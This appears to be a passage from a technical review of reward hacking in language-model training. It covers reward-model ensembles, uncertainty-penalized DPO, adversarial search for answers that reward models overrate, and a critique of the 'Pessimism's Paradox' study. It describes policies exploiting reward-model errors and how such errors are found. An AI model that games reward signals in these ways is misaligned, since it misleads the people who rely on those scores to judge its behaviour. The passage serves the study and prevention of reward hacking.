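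Adding more reward models would not solve this. The 2026 paper *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the policy that is best for the members' average score, including any bias they share. It offers this as an explanation of Eisenstein and colleagues' results. If each member has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and all of them share an error of 1, averaging five members reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 0.03. The shared error remains 1 and has no effect on how much the members disagree.

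This may also explain why Coste and colleagues' results were so much better. Randomly reversed labels produce errors that differ between reward models, and an ensemble can detect such errors. Their stand-in for human judges may also have shared some biases with the reward models trained on its labels. If both scored long answers higher, for example, length would have counted as quality.

Ensembles that use fewer computing resources have even less variety. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with one shared body and three scoring heads, which did about as well as three separate reward models while using far fewer computing resources. But the judge was a larger model from the same OPT family as the reward models, so the test could easily miss errors that the family shares.

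### Penalties in direct preference training

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as a reward:

implicit reward = β · ln(new probability / starting probability)

Training increases the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way. An update at a gap of −2 is about seven times as strong as one at +2. This is useful if the labels are right, but it also gives mislabeled pairs a lot of influence.

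Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, try to reduce this influence by using disagreement among five reward models as a measure of uncertainty. Their first version subtracts the uncertainty from each answer's reward. The training objective uses the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the penalty cancels out when both answers have the same uncertainty. Their preferred version prevents this by multiplying each reward by a factor that falls as the uncertainty rises.

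However, the multiplication is not always pessimistic. A factor of 0.75 lowers a reward of 2 to 1.5 but raises a reward of −2 to −1.5. The new training objective also multiplies the implicit rewards, and therefore the updates, by the inverse of the factor. At the start, when all implicit rewards are zero, an uncertain pair therefore gets a stronger update than in ordinary DPO. The updates weaken only later, once the model ranks the pair as labeled.

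The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. Its answers received an average reward of −0.001 after ordinary DPO, 0.021 with the best subtracted penalty and 0.099 with the best multiplied one, each with a standard error of 0.011. The preferred answers in the dataset averaged 0.306. Only the multiplied penalty clearly beat ordinary DPO. The evidence for that improvement is limited because Houliston and colleagues scored the answers with the same kind of reward models they had used to estimate uncertainty. These models picked the preferred answer in only 67 percent of test pairs, and an error they share would raise the score without improving the answers.

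### Searching for overrated answers

Developers can look for answers that a reward model overrates before reward hacking appears. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to find such answers. The language model earns a high reward when the target reward model scores its answer above the average for ordinary answers and a second reward model scores it very low.

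The search succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. In a successful attack, the reward model scored the answer higher than an ordinary one, but human or AI judges preferred the ordinary one. Some of these answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested when disagreement between two reward models predicts answer quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary answers but −0.70 on answers from the search. Penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise to the scores of ordinary answers and help only with extreme ones. The stronger correlation partly reflects how the search works. All of its answers score well with the target model, so disagreement depends mainly on how low the second model scores them,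 and that score is itself a prediction of quality.

They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning against the retrained models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Like conservative objective models, this method lowers the scores of what a search finds, so the finished reward model has built-in pessimism. But it uses an explicit uncertainty estimate to decide which answers to lower. It leaves alone answers that both reward models score highly, which should reduce over-caution.

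The same rule makes the search miss errors that both models share. When both overrate an answer, such as a needless list, the search earns little reward for it, so the search is unlikely to produce it and retraining will not correct the error. Finding these confident errors requires a judge that doesn't share them, such as a person or a fact-checking tool.

### "Pessimism's Paradox"

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that caution in a first stage of training can make reward hacking worse in a second. The study trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. To create an implicit reward gap of 2 between two answers, the model must change their relative odds by a factor of about 630 at the lowest β but only 2.3 at the highest.

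Each of the three models then continued training on the GSM8K math problems. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on general comparisons of chat answers. The researchers measured true performance as the share of problems the model solved. To measure damage, they divided the reward and this share by their starting values, subtracted the second ratio from the first, and summed the difference over the steps where it was positive. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

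The proposed explanation is that a larger β makes the model's answers less varied. Those answers would fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree more, and further training would then exploit the errors behind that disagreement. The average disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

The paper's other measurements do not support this explanation well. The entropy of the models' outputs, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at all three settings, between 0.81 and 0.82. During the second stage, it rose slightly in the most cautious model, although the explanation predicts a fall. Sahoo and colleagues also argue that cautious models produce answers unlike the reward models' training data, but they found that the cautious models' answers were slightly closer to that data. Their proof is meant to show that a larger β reduces entropy, but the derivation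 gives the opposite result.

The damage figures are also weak evidence. The paper tested only three settings of β and gives no error bars. Even if β had no effect, damage would rise with each increase in β one time in six by chance. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious first-stage training from the effect of changing that penalty.

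The damage calculation has a further problem. The difference between the two ratios was negative most of the time, and at the lowest β it reached about −3 million. A difference that large can arise only if a starting value was close to zero. For example, if a model solved none of the problems in its first test and 36 percent in a later one, the tiny number that the formula uses to avoid dividing by zero would produce a difference of about −3 million. Steps with a negative difference count as zero damage, and the remaining positive steps depend on the same unstable ratios.

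Even a reliable result would apply only to a narrow kind of caution. DPO with a large β keeps a policy close to its starting point, but unlike a conservative objective model or reward model, it doesn't give unfamiliar answers low scores. The experiment didn't test an uncertainty penalty either, because the second stage maximized the plain average of the reward models' scores and ignored their disagreement. The general concern that cautious training can hinder later learning is still reasonable, and Ni, Jain and colleagues raise it for policies that rarely try uncertain actions. To show that caution also increases reward hacking, an experiment would need several runs at each setting, the same KL penalty in every second stage, and results reported as raw counts of problems solved.
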